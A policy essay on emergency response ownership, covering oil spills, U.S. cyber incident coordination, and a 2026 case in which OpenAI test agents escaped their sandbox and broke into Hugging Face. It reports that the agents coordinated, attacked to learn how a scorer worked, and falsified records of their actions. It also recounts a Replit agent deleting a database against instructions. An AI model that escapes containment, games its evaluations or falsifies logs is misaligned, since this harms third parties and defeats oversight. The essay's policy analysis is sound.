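Coast Guard officers told the commission's staff that they had assumed the worst from the start, whatever the estimates. The staff thought that a better estimate might still have led to the appointment of a national commander sooner. The delay resembles Chertoff's hesitation over the Catastrophic Incident Annex, though it did less harm because a federal coordinator was already directing the work. The current regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Spills of national significance*, still leaves the decision to judgement, since it says the head of the Coast Guard "may" make the declaration.

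Admiral Thad Allen, who had taken over the federal response to Katrina from Michael Brown, became national incident commander. The regulations required him to speak to the public and affected parties in the coordinator's place and to coordinate resources nationally, but specified almost nothing else about the job. Allen decided to deal with politicians and the press so that the coordinator and the command posts could concentrate on the oil. In his report as National Incident Commander, he noted that a presidential directive also gave the Secretary of Homeland Security a leading role in major incidents, so two systems of national leadership overlapped.

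Washington added a third layer. Under the plan, standing teams from many agencies decided questions such as where to spray dispersants, the chemicals that break up oil. Once dispersants became controversial, Lisa Jackson, the head of the EPA, made those decisions herself. This may have made her more accountable, but responders could no longer tell who had authority over a tool they had planned to use.

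### Governors who expected to lead

The Gulf states knew hurricanes, and hurricane law puts the states first. Under the National Contingency Plan they found themselves junior partners.

| | After a hurricane | After a coastal oil spill |
|---|---|---|
| Who directs the response | The state | The federal coordinator |
| What the other level does | Washington sends money, staff and supplies | The state joins the unified command |
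| Who pays | Largely the federal government | The company responsible |

Staff of the House Oversight Committee (2012) called the choice between these two legal regimes one of three crucial decisions facing President Barack Obama. In Louisiana, advisers to Governor Bobby Jindal reportedly spent days working out which law applied. The state had a designated oil spill coordinator, Roland Guidry, who reported to the unified command when summoned. After about eleven days, Jindal removed him from the command and took the post himself. Louisiana's decisions then had to pass through the governor's office, which slowed them. The other Gulf governors also replaced their coordinators in the command at some point.

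State officials had signed the spill plans, but their superiors seem not to have understood them. One official, shown a plan with his signature on it, reportedly told a Coast Guard officer, "I didn't sign that." The officer took him to mean that nobody had ever explained the plan to him. Parish leaders were even less involved in the planning. A Coast Guard commander said he had regularly invited them to meetings but they seldom came, while the parishes said nobody had asked them to the exercises.

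The worst quarrels concerned boom, the floating barrier that holds oil back from the shore, which residents could see and count. Jindal said he had asked for 5 million feet and received 786,185. Each state wanted its whole shoreline covered, and federal staff were told to "keep the parishes happy". Crews laid boom where they expected no oil, and in channels where the current made it useless. In July, when a storm approached and the Coast Guard tried to remove equipment, parish leaders issued orders against moving it, and responders faced threats of arrest.

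BP made the distribution of boom harder to control by giving four states $25 million each on May 5 and making further payments later. States and parishes could spend the money without the federal coordinator's approval. Some bought boom with it, which left less for the unified command to place where the risk was highest.

These owners were rivals, although the law was clear about which of them had the final say. A federal coordinator cannot easily overrule an elected governor whose voters are watching oil come ashore. Governors also had reason to be suspicious. Officials in Mississippi and Alabama felt that the federal government was ignoring them, as it had after Katrina. Relations improved once the Coast Guard stationed senior officers in each parish and coastal county, and the commission's staff thought that doing so earlier would have helped. The spill plans for Alaska and San Francisco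 already included a role for a local coordinator.

### The polluter at the wellhead

During the spill response, Coast Guard officers and BP staff worked side by side on the surface, and in some chains of command an officer reported to a BP employee. BP had far more control at the well, because it ran the underwater robots and the ships above them. Coast Guard officers in theory approved every step there, but their expertise was in cleaning oil off the sea, so at first they acted more as observers than as participants.

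A company in that position has a reason to make the leak look small. The civil penalty was $1,000 for each barrel spilled, or $3,000 in cases of gross negligence. The basic penalty would have been $1 million a day at BP's early estimate and $5 million at the government's first revision. Government scientists eventually put the flow at more than 50,000 barrels a day. This doesn't prove that BP understated its figures, but scientists who wanted to measure the leak had to go through BP to reach it. The commission's staff suggested closer oversight where the company's interests diverge from the public's, and gave the flow rate as the leading example.

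The government gained control of the effort to plug the well in a way nobody had planned. In late May or early June, the White House asked that a team of scientists under the energy secretary, Steven Chu, be given a larger role. The team then approved or vetoed BP's plans, although the National Contingency Plan gave the Department of Energy no role in responding to a spill.

### What other emergencies can borrow

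The most useful feature of the spill rules is that they assign a leader according to where the oil is, which takes no judgement to establish. Officials can lose a lot of time when a step depends on whether things are bad enough, as happened with COVID-19, Katrina and the nine days before the spill became one of national significance. Other emergencies could have a default owner from the first report, with the threshold determining only how much help that owner gets. They could just as easily borrow the explicit handover. In March 2020, FEMA took over the pandemic response while the written plan still named the health department as the lead.

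Plans also need to reach the politicians who will be under pressure to abandon them. Louisiana's governor took over from a trained coordinator who knew the system, without knowing it himself.

The rest is harder to transfer to other kinds of emergency. The rule that the first to arrive takes command requires a physical site. Fires and spills have one that a commander can map and fence off, whereas AIG's losses were scattered through contracts and collateral calls. Fire crews and spill crews also know what kind of harm they are fighting, and many of them meet each year in exercises or on real incidents, so they already know what a stranger's job title means. Deepwater Horizon combined a familiar emergency on the beaches with an unfamiliar one at the wellhead. For the beaches, the Coast Guard had a command structure, trained people and enough skimmers by the end of May. But hardly anyone in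 government had the expertise needed at the wellhead, so the officer with the legal power to direct BP had to depend on BP to explain what was happening.

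## Major cyberattacks: dividing the response by task

Under the rules for oil spills, the location of the oil determines who leads the response. Leadership in a network intrusion can't be assigned this way, because the intruder may sit in one country, work through rented machines in several others and reach victims in every American state. Responders also don't know at first who the intruder is. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, someone broke into a series of Defense Department computers, partly by way of a network in the United Arab Emirates. Officials feared that Iraq was responsible, but investigators eventually traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and an 18-year-old in Israel who had been coaching them.

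Until then, the event could have been an act of war or an ordinary crime, and it was also a fault in some badly maintained computers. Different agencies could have claimed it on each ground, and their aims conflict. A detective may want to leave the intruder connected for a while to identify them, whereas the victim wants the intruder out and the machines working. An intelligence agency may prefer that nobody react, because a reaction could reveal how the agency learned of the intrusion.

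### Three leads and no commander

In July 2016 President Barack Obama signed a directive, PPD-41, that divided the response to major cyberattacks among lead agencies by task. The published text, *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (White House, 2016), assigns the work as follows.

| Task | Who leads | What the work involves |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | Justice Department, through the FBI | Gathering evidence, identifying the attacker, disrupting the attack |
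| Asset response | Department of Homeland Security, through a centre that is now part of CISA | Helping victims repair their systems, warning others at risk |
| Intelligence support | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Assembling what is known about the threat and finding the gaps |
| The victim's own affairs | The victim | Keeping services running, telling customers, meeting legal duties |

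All four kinds of work happen at the same time. The first agency to learn of an incident must quickly tell the others. This guards against each agency leaving the response to another, but only if the first agency recognises what it has found.

A cyber incident counts as "significant" if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, health or safety, even if that harm has not yet occurred. Agencies also rate incidents on a severity scale from zero to five, and a rating of three or higher counts as significant.

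A Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which brings the lead agencies together, can form without any single official declaring that a significant incident has occurred. Two National Security Council committees or the Cyber Response Group, a standing White House panel, can order one. Any two agencies that usually sit on that panel can also request one. A group must form if the incident hits a company on a confidential list of those whose failure could be catastrophic. This is a much lower bar than the one set before Katrina by the Catastrophic Incident Annex, which went unused because one official did not activate it.

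The group has limited power because each agency keeps control of its own people and equipment unless agency heads agree otherwise. Disagreements go first to the Cyber Response Group and then to the National Security Council. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) made the President's cybersecurity coordinator, or an equivalent successor, chair of the Cyber Response Group. The White House abolished the coordinator's post in 2018. Congress created a National Cyber Director in January 2021, partly to have one central official again, but did not give the director command of the three lead agencies.

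In a ransomware attack in July 2021, the task of pursuing the attackers conflicted with the task of helping the victims. Criminals used software from the company Kaseya to lock the files of between 800 and 1,500 businesses. The FBI secretly obtained a key to unlock them, then held it for nearly three weeks while it prepared an operation against the gang. The gang went offline before the FBI could act. Christopher Wray, the bureau's director, told senators that it had made the decision jointly with other agencies and that such choices are complex. That is probably true, and giving out the key would have warned the gang. But some victims spent those weeks rebuilding systems that the key could have restored, and nobody outside the agencies could tell who had made the decision.

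### SolarWinds: nine months unseen, three days to organise

The Texas company SolarWinds made Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in Orion's updates, which up to 18,000 customers installed from March 2020 onwards. The hackers then exploited selected customers, including about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, according to The Washington Times (2021).

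The government had an early chance to notice the breach. Wired reported in 2023 that Justice Department staff had seen a trial copy of Orion contacting an unfamiliar machine in late May 2020. They brought in two security teams and asked SolarWinds, whose engineers found no flaw. The department said it had told CISA at the time, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect sensitive government networks, complained that nobody had told it. The report looks like the start of a national emergency only in hindsight, because one odd server is easy to dismiss.

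FireEye, a private cybersecurity company, found the code in Orion while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools, and went public on December 13. CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the software that night. On December 16 the FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office announced that they had formed a coordination group with support from the NSA, as Defense Daily's *FBI, CISA, ODNI Coordinating Whole-Of-Government Response To Cyber Hack* reported. The response was quick and the plan worked as its designers intended, but by then the hackers had been inside some networks for most of a year.

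Victims were slow to learn about one another. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate in February 2021 that his company could see which agencies the hackers had entered but that its contracts barred it from telling the rest of the government. Microsoft had to inform each agency separately and ask it to contact CISA itself. That May, an executive order directed officials to remove such terms from federal contracts.

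People also disagreed about whether anyone was leading the response. Early that February, Senators Mark Warner and Marco Rubio, each party's senior member on the Senate intelligence committee, called the response "disjointed and disorganized" and urged the heads of the FBI, CISA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to name a leader. The White House answered that Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, already had the job, which had not been clear to the senators after weeks of official briefings.

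President Joe Biden's officials formed a second coordination group in March 2021, after hackers linked to China broke into tens of thousands of servers running Microsoft Exchange, an e-mail program. For the first time, the officials invited private companies to take part. The FBI obtained a court's permission to delete the hackers' backdoors from hundreds of privately owned servers, many of whose owners did not know they had a problem. Repair work was nominally CISA's task, but only the FBI had a way to get a warrant. Neuberger stood both groups down on April 19, citing faster patching and fewer victims, according to the White House's *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2021).

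GAO reviewed the two responses in January 2022. Agencies told its auditors that a central forum had improved coordination and that working with companies had made the response more efficient. They also said that sharing information among themselves was often slow and difficult, and that some agencies had kept too few records to show what the hackers had done. Jennifer Franks, who worked on the review, told Federal News Network that it examined how the groups came together, not the forensics of the break-ins. The review is therefore decent evidence that the forum helped its participants, but it provides little evidence of how much damage the forum prevented.

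A fuller inquiry never happened. In May 2021, Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled loosely on the body that investigates air crashes, and directed it to study SolarWinds first, but the board examined a different flaw. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies.

### Colonial Pipeline: a computer crime that became a fuel shortage

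Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast. Early on May 7, 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a company computer. A criminal group called DarkSide had locked business systems after getting in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. Colonial shut the whole pipeline in case the group could reach its controls too. It stayed shut for five days. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of filling stations ran out of fuel.

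Colonial called the FBI that morning, and the FBI told CISA. Four days later Brandon Wales, CISA's acting director, testified that Colonial had not contacted his agency and that he did not think it would have if the FBI had not told CISA. CISA was still waiting for technical details it could use to warn other companies, which Wales did not find surprising so early in an investigation. Still, CISA was the lead agency for helping victims, and it depended on the FBI to learn of the attack and then on Colonial's private consultants for the facts.

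The wider emergency was mainly about fuel supplies, not computers. The White House gave the Energy Department the lead on those supplies. The transport department relaxed limits on truck drivers' hours, and the Environmental Protection Agency waived some fuel standards. PPD-41 allows for this by including the agency that deals with an affected industry in the coordination group, but its three main tasks do not include maintaining fuel supplies.

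Nobody had required pipeline companies to protect themselves, either. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for airport screening, was responsible for pipeline security but relied on voluntary guidelines. GAO reported in 2018 that in one year the TSA had only one full-time employee working on pipeline security. Within three weeks of the attack, the TSA ordered pipeline companies to report incidents to CISA and to name someone it could reach at any hour. Clearer federal roles would not have restarted the pipeline any sooner, though. A year after the attack, the pipeline safety regulator proposed a fine of nearly $1 million, arguing that Colonial's failure to plan for a manual restart had made the national disruption worse.

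Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, decided to pay 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. The Justice Department recovered most of the bitcoin in June.

### Who has to be told

The government mostly learned of intrusions when victims chose to report them, an arrangement that both attacks made harder to defend. In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which requires reports to CISA. The FBI and CISA had disagreed over the bill. Lisa Monaco, the deputy attorney general, complained that an earlier draft left the FBI "on the sidelines". CISA's director, Jen Easterly, supported the bill and promised to share the reports. Under the final law, reports still go to CISA, which must pass each one to other relevant agencies within 24 hours.

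The law does not take full effect until CISA writes a final rule. CISA proposed one in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes part of the later delay to a shutdown at the Department of Homeland Security. The rule reached the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). It would give companies 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies and companies covered by orders for particular industries, such as the TSA's, have to report, so most victims can still keep quiet nearly six years after SolarWinds.

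Companies reasonably complain that the rule would add to the reporting many of them already do. CISA estimated that its 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations, and a government study in 2023 counted 45 federal reporting requirements in force, run by 22 agencies. Filling in several forms during an attack would take engineers away from responding to it. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, has promised that the final rule will fit with existing duties, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). CISA would also receive far more reports than it does now, with at least a third fewer staff, according to Axios' *Trump administration drops first cybersecurity strategy of second term* (2026).

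The White House plans to re-examine PPD-41, according to four unnamed people cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025). The new cyber strategy came out in March 2026 without the action plan that was supposed to accompany it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy*. Responders still have PPD-41 as their framework, but the White House may change it.

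### Britain's single front door

Britain opened its National Cyber Security Centre in October 2016, a few months after Obama signed PPD-41. The centre merged several existing teams inside GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. A company under attack has one place to call for technical help, and the centre also advises the public and draws on secret intelligence. The National Crime Agency and the police still investigate the criminals, and sector regulators still enforce the rules. In a national emergency, ministers take the strategic decisions through COBR while the centre coordinates the work.

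The first big test came in May 2017, when the WannaCry ransomware disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, found that the health department had a plan but had not tested it locally, and that it was not immediately clear who should lead the response. Not all hospitals knew where to report the attack, and they contacted various bodies, including the local police. The National Cyber Security Centre was only seven months old, which excuses some of the confusion, but an exercise would have prevented most of it cheaply.

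Later reviews are generally positive about the centre but raise concerns about the arrangements around it. Parliament's national security committee warned in 2018 that demand for the centre's help was outpacing its resources, and that no minister was clearly responsible for cyber security across government. In 2023 the same committee recommended moving ransomware policy from the Home Office to the Cabinet Office, under the deputy prime minister, but the government refused.

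Reporting also remains split. Operators of essential services have had to report serious incidents to their regulator, while data breaches go to the privacy regulator. The government introduced a bill in November 2025 that would require operators to report to their regulator and the centre simultaneously, with an initial report within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72.

Britain's arrangement is easier for a victim to use than the American one, but whether it produces a better response is less certain, since no review has compared the two on similar attacks. The American separation of roles also has an advantage, because a company that would hesitate to let an intelligence agency into its network can call CISA, a civilian body. The Colonial attack shows, though, that a company may not think to call it.

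### Adding AI to the cyber plan

In June 2024 CISA ran the federal government's first exercise for a security incident involving AI. More than 50 specialists from agencies and companies spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through an imagined attack on an AI system. CISA held a second exercise in September at Scale AI, a San Francisco company that supplies data for training AI models. The agency used lessons from both exercises in its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025.

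The playbook is mainly a guide to sharing information. It gives companies a checklist of what to report about an attack or a weakness, and sets out how CISA will analyse the report and pass it on, and how it can bring the parties together if the problem is serious. Participation is voluntary, and the division of leads in PPD-41 is unchanged. The Department of Homeland Security also plans a separate centre for sharing information about threats to AI, according to ExecutiveGov.

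This is useful when somebody attacks an AI system, but AI can also do harm when nobody has attacked it. In July 2025 an AI agent made by Replit, a software company, deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it to change nothing. The customer had given the agent access to the database.

| What goes wrong | Within the playbook? | A cyber incident under PPD-41? |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the weights of a frontier AI model (the numbers that make it work) | Yes | Yes |
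| An attacker hides instructions in a web page and an AI agent obeys them | Yes | Yes |
| An AI agent with proper access deletes a company's records | Probably not | Yes |
| A hospital's model begins recommending wrong doses after an update | No | Doubtful |
| A chatbot helps someone make a poison | No | No |

PPD-41 defines a cyber incident by the danger to computers and data and does not require an attacker, so an AI agent's mistake can qualify. If the harm were large enough, a coordination group could form, but its members' assigned tasks would not fit the incident. The FBI would be looking for a culprit who might not exist. CISA could help the victim restore its records. Although the response would have three lead agencies, nobody would have the job of finding out why the model behaved that way, or of getting its developer to stop thousands of other copies from doing the same.

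PPD-41 also treats the company at the centre of an incident as its victim. Responders are to protect the company's sensitive information and generally let it decide when to notify other companies and the public. This makes sense when the company has been robbed, because a company that expects embarrassment may not call for help. But the developer of an AI agent that has damaged someone else's systems could claim the same treatment, just when other companies running the agent most need to know what happened.

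## The Hugging Face break-in, July 2026: an AI incident whose source did not know it was the source

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, but neither company knew who was behind it. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies took three more days to realise that they were investigating the same event.

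OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking so that the scores would reflect their full ability. Each agent was meant to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer without internet access. The agents got out through flaws in the software that supplied them with code packages. They got into Hugging Face with passwords and keys that people had left exposed online and through flaws in how the site handled datasets.

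### What the agents were after

The best independent evidence comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had built an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face.

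Many of these agents had exercises that nobody could solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents looked for a way to cheat instead. OpenAI first said the attack was an attempt to steal test answers. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they already had the answers and believed the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this. Some agents' recorded reasoning described the attack as probably unauthorised. One agent paused over this, and another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

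METR's account is much weaker on the people involved. OpenAI limited the inquiry to June 26 through July 13, excluded its own investigation and repairs, and could redact anything not already public. METR accepted no payment and disclosed these terms, but almost all the evidence about which employees knew what, and when, comes from OpenAI.

### Two months of warnings

In a technical report published on August 26, OpenAI described several chances to catch the problem early. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it, possibly because signs of hacking did not look strange in a hacking test.

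On July 5, after the agents overloaded the package software and knocked it offline, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the software, closed the gaps they knew about and restarted the security tests on July 7. The leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. By July 8, agents were back on the internet.

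| Date | What the companies knew | Who could have stopped the agents | Who had to tell whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 8–10 | Neither knew that agents were online and had found 14 working Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI, by ending the test | Nobody, since nobody knew |
| July 11–13 | Hugging Face detected an intruder at about the end of the attack. OpenAI did not know | OpenAI everywhere, Hugging Face on its own servers | Hugging Face, to tell affected customers where the law required it |
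| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the attack and said it had told law enforcement. It did not know whose agents they were | OpenAI | As before |
| July 17 | OpenAI knew of the break-in but not of its own part in it | OpenAI | OpenAI had no known duty |
| July 19 | An alarm led OpenAI to its own agents, but it saw no link to Hugging Face | OpenAI, which began to stop the test | Nobody under California's AI law, as the state reads it |
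| July 20 | Both companies made the connection | OpenAI, which blocked the test entirely | As on July 19 |
| July 21 | OpenAI told the public | OpenAI | As on July 19 |

Hugging Face's chronology of the attack starts on July 9, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI dates the break-in itself to July 11 to 13. The dates seem to differ because the companies define the start of the attack differently. On July 9 the agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and later used it as a base for the main attack.

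The disagreement over when OpenAI noticed matters more. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the alarm on July 19, but the statement does not explain how OpenAI linked the activity to the break-in at Hugging Face. Forlini reports that Reuters found OpenAI's staff began to see signs of the escape only on the weekend after Hugging Face's announcement. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI made the link, drawing on a talk the company gave at a security conference. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and learned that it had already cancelled some in response to the break-in.

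OpenAI had seen its agents misbehave in May, had found a serious breach of its own systems by July 5, and learned on July 20 that the agents had attacked another company. The dates in circulation differ because they refer to different discoveries. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode AI, argued that even after the August reports, it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when.

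### California's reporting law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of frontier AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are confidential, and members of the public can also file them through a portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

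The text of the Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm. The Act defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, for example through a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight.
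- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". He was clearly right about three of the four criteria, since nobody died or was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

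The deception clause is less clear. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads it as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. METR later found that agents had worked on falsifying the records of their actions, and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. They did this to fool the scorer, which may or may not count as the developer's "monitoring". The state would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Snow testified 16 days before METR published these findings. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local afterwards that the Act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

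A wider definition would have helped only if OpenAI had applied it early. If the Act had covered what the internal team saw in late May, a report would have been due in the first half of June, a month before the attack. A report prompted by the alarm of June 27 would have been due on July 12, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. The Act's reporting provisions also require the Office of Emergency Services to review each report and allow it to pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but they give it no power to halt a test.

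State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which OpenAI's leaders opposed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), also concluded that California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Europe's reporting rules may have had a similar gap, since they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally (The Next Web, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

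### What Washington was told

At the end of July, it was still unclear from the public record when any federal body had learned of the attack, or by what channel. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, states that the company had reported the attack to law enforcement agencies, but does not name them. Reuters identified the FBI, which declined to comment when Forlini asked. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not name any. OpenAI's later description of its response names the outside lawyers, security consultants, researchers and companies it worked with, but no public agency.

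If the FBI did receive the report, it could investigate a crime and look for the attacker. For at least four days that was the right approach, because Hugging Face had good reason to think a criminal or foreign state was responsible. Once OpenAI came forward, there was no attacker in the usual sense. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted it was unclear whether his company would withdraw its complaint. PPD-41, the federal plan for cyberattacks, would have made CISA the lead agency for helping Hugging Face recover, but neither company's public account mentions asking CISA for help.

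### The company's failure and the government's

OpenAI controlled the agents, the test and the computers they ran on, and could have stopped everything at any hour, but no one there had the job of putting the pieces together. The leaders who handled the breach in July did not know about the message board that a different team had seen in May. OpenAI came close to admitting this gap when it wrote that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incident. Its report refers to "an internal team", "on-call response staff" and "leaders", and readers cannot tell which post had the final say on June 27. Thompson made the same complaint about the commission on the September 11 attacks.

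OpenAI also had a sort of untriggered plan. Its AI safety incident response plan had no procedure for misbehaving agents until after the break-in. It now expects staff to pause the activity concerned if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false. This threshold is better than those in most of the government plans in earlier sections because doubt leads to a pause instead of more waiting. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If so, competent monitoring by the company could have prevented the incident without help from any government.

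Better monitoring at OpenAI would not have closed the gap in government responsibility. SB 53 named an office to receive reports, but the law's threshold was not met, so the state's plan also went untriggered. Had a report arrived, the office would have been responsible for the incident without having the authority to act on it. Nobody outside OpenAI had the job of checking whether its tests were safe to restart on July 7, or of finding the other victims. The agents had used accounts on four other services, and on July 28 OpenAI was still promising to notify service owners.

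There is no public sign that government agencies deferred to one another, and the incident had no rival owners in July. State attorneys general took an interest later. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026), and a coalition of 15 states demanded answers (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). These requests for documents overlap, but they are not conflicting orders.

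### Did anyone need the state?

One could reasonably argue that none of this mattered because Hugging Face coped. It detected the attack with its own AI tools, removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and published an account within days. Its analysis agents worked through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours. The attacking agents had reached 41 of its production servers and copied private code, but the company later reported that they had accessed only five customer datasets and had not affected the models and packages its users rely on. A government team would probably have arrived later and known less about the systems.

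But Hugging Face is an AI company, with staff and computers that few other targets have. When it asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the requests were blocked by safeguards that could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight Chinese model that it could run itself. A hospital trust like those that WannaCry hit in 2017, which were unsure even whom to call, could hardly have run its own model.

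The attack was also mild. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, pointed out that whenever an agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. Hugging Face's defence does not by itself explain why the attack ended. METR found that many of the agents' runs stopped early on July 12, for reasons it could not establish, and that the attack then wound down.

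After the attack on Hugging Face was contained, OpenAI's agents went on attacking OpenAI's own network until July 19, when they gained administrator control of part of it and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. If they had attacked another outside company that week, Hugging Face could not have stopped them. Nor could it have warned OpenAI, because it did not know that the agents were OpenAI's.

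Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also got into other organisations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. SB 53 did not cover those cases either.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, already had some authority over OpenAI. In 2025 he approved its restructuring under a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. He claimed that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". Under SB 53, however, incident reports go to a different office.

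Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16, 2026, under California's law against unfair business practices and for public nuisance, which concerns harm to rights that a whole community shares (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). His central claim about responsibility is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). On this view, the agents' independence is no defence, because the company built them, switched off their safeguards and ignored the warnings. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had told the public about only 27.

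*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also points to the detailed reports it published and the safeguards it has added. Its point about other laboratories has some force, given what Anthropic and Meta disclosed, but the defence is weaker because OpenAI had seen its own agents reaching the internet six weeks before the attack.

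Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices. The orders may matter more than the money, since they could bind OpenAI's future tests. But OpenAI would still have to notice when a test was going wrong, because a court has no staff watching the agents.

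## Who would own an AI emergency in the United States

On June 2, 2026, about five weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the security of advanced AI. The order gave duties to many federal bodies, and a national security memorandum added more on June 5. The order does not name anyone to run the response if an AI system causes an emergency. Officials would have to rely on older plans for cyberattacks, health emergencies and disasters, which cover some AI emergencies much better than others.

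### Duties under the June order and memorandum

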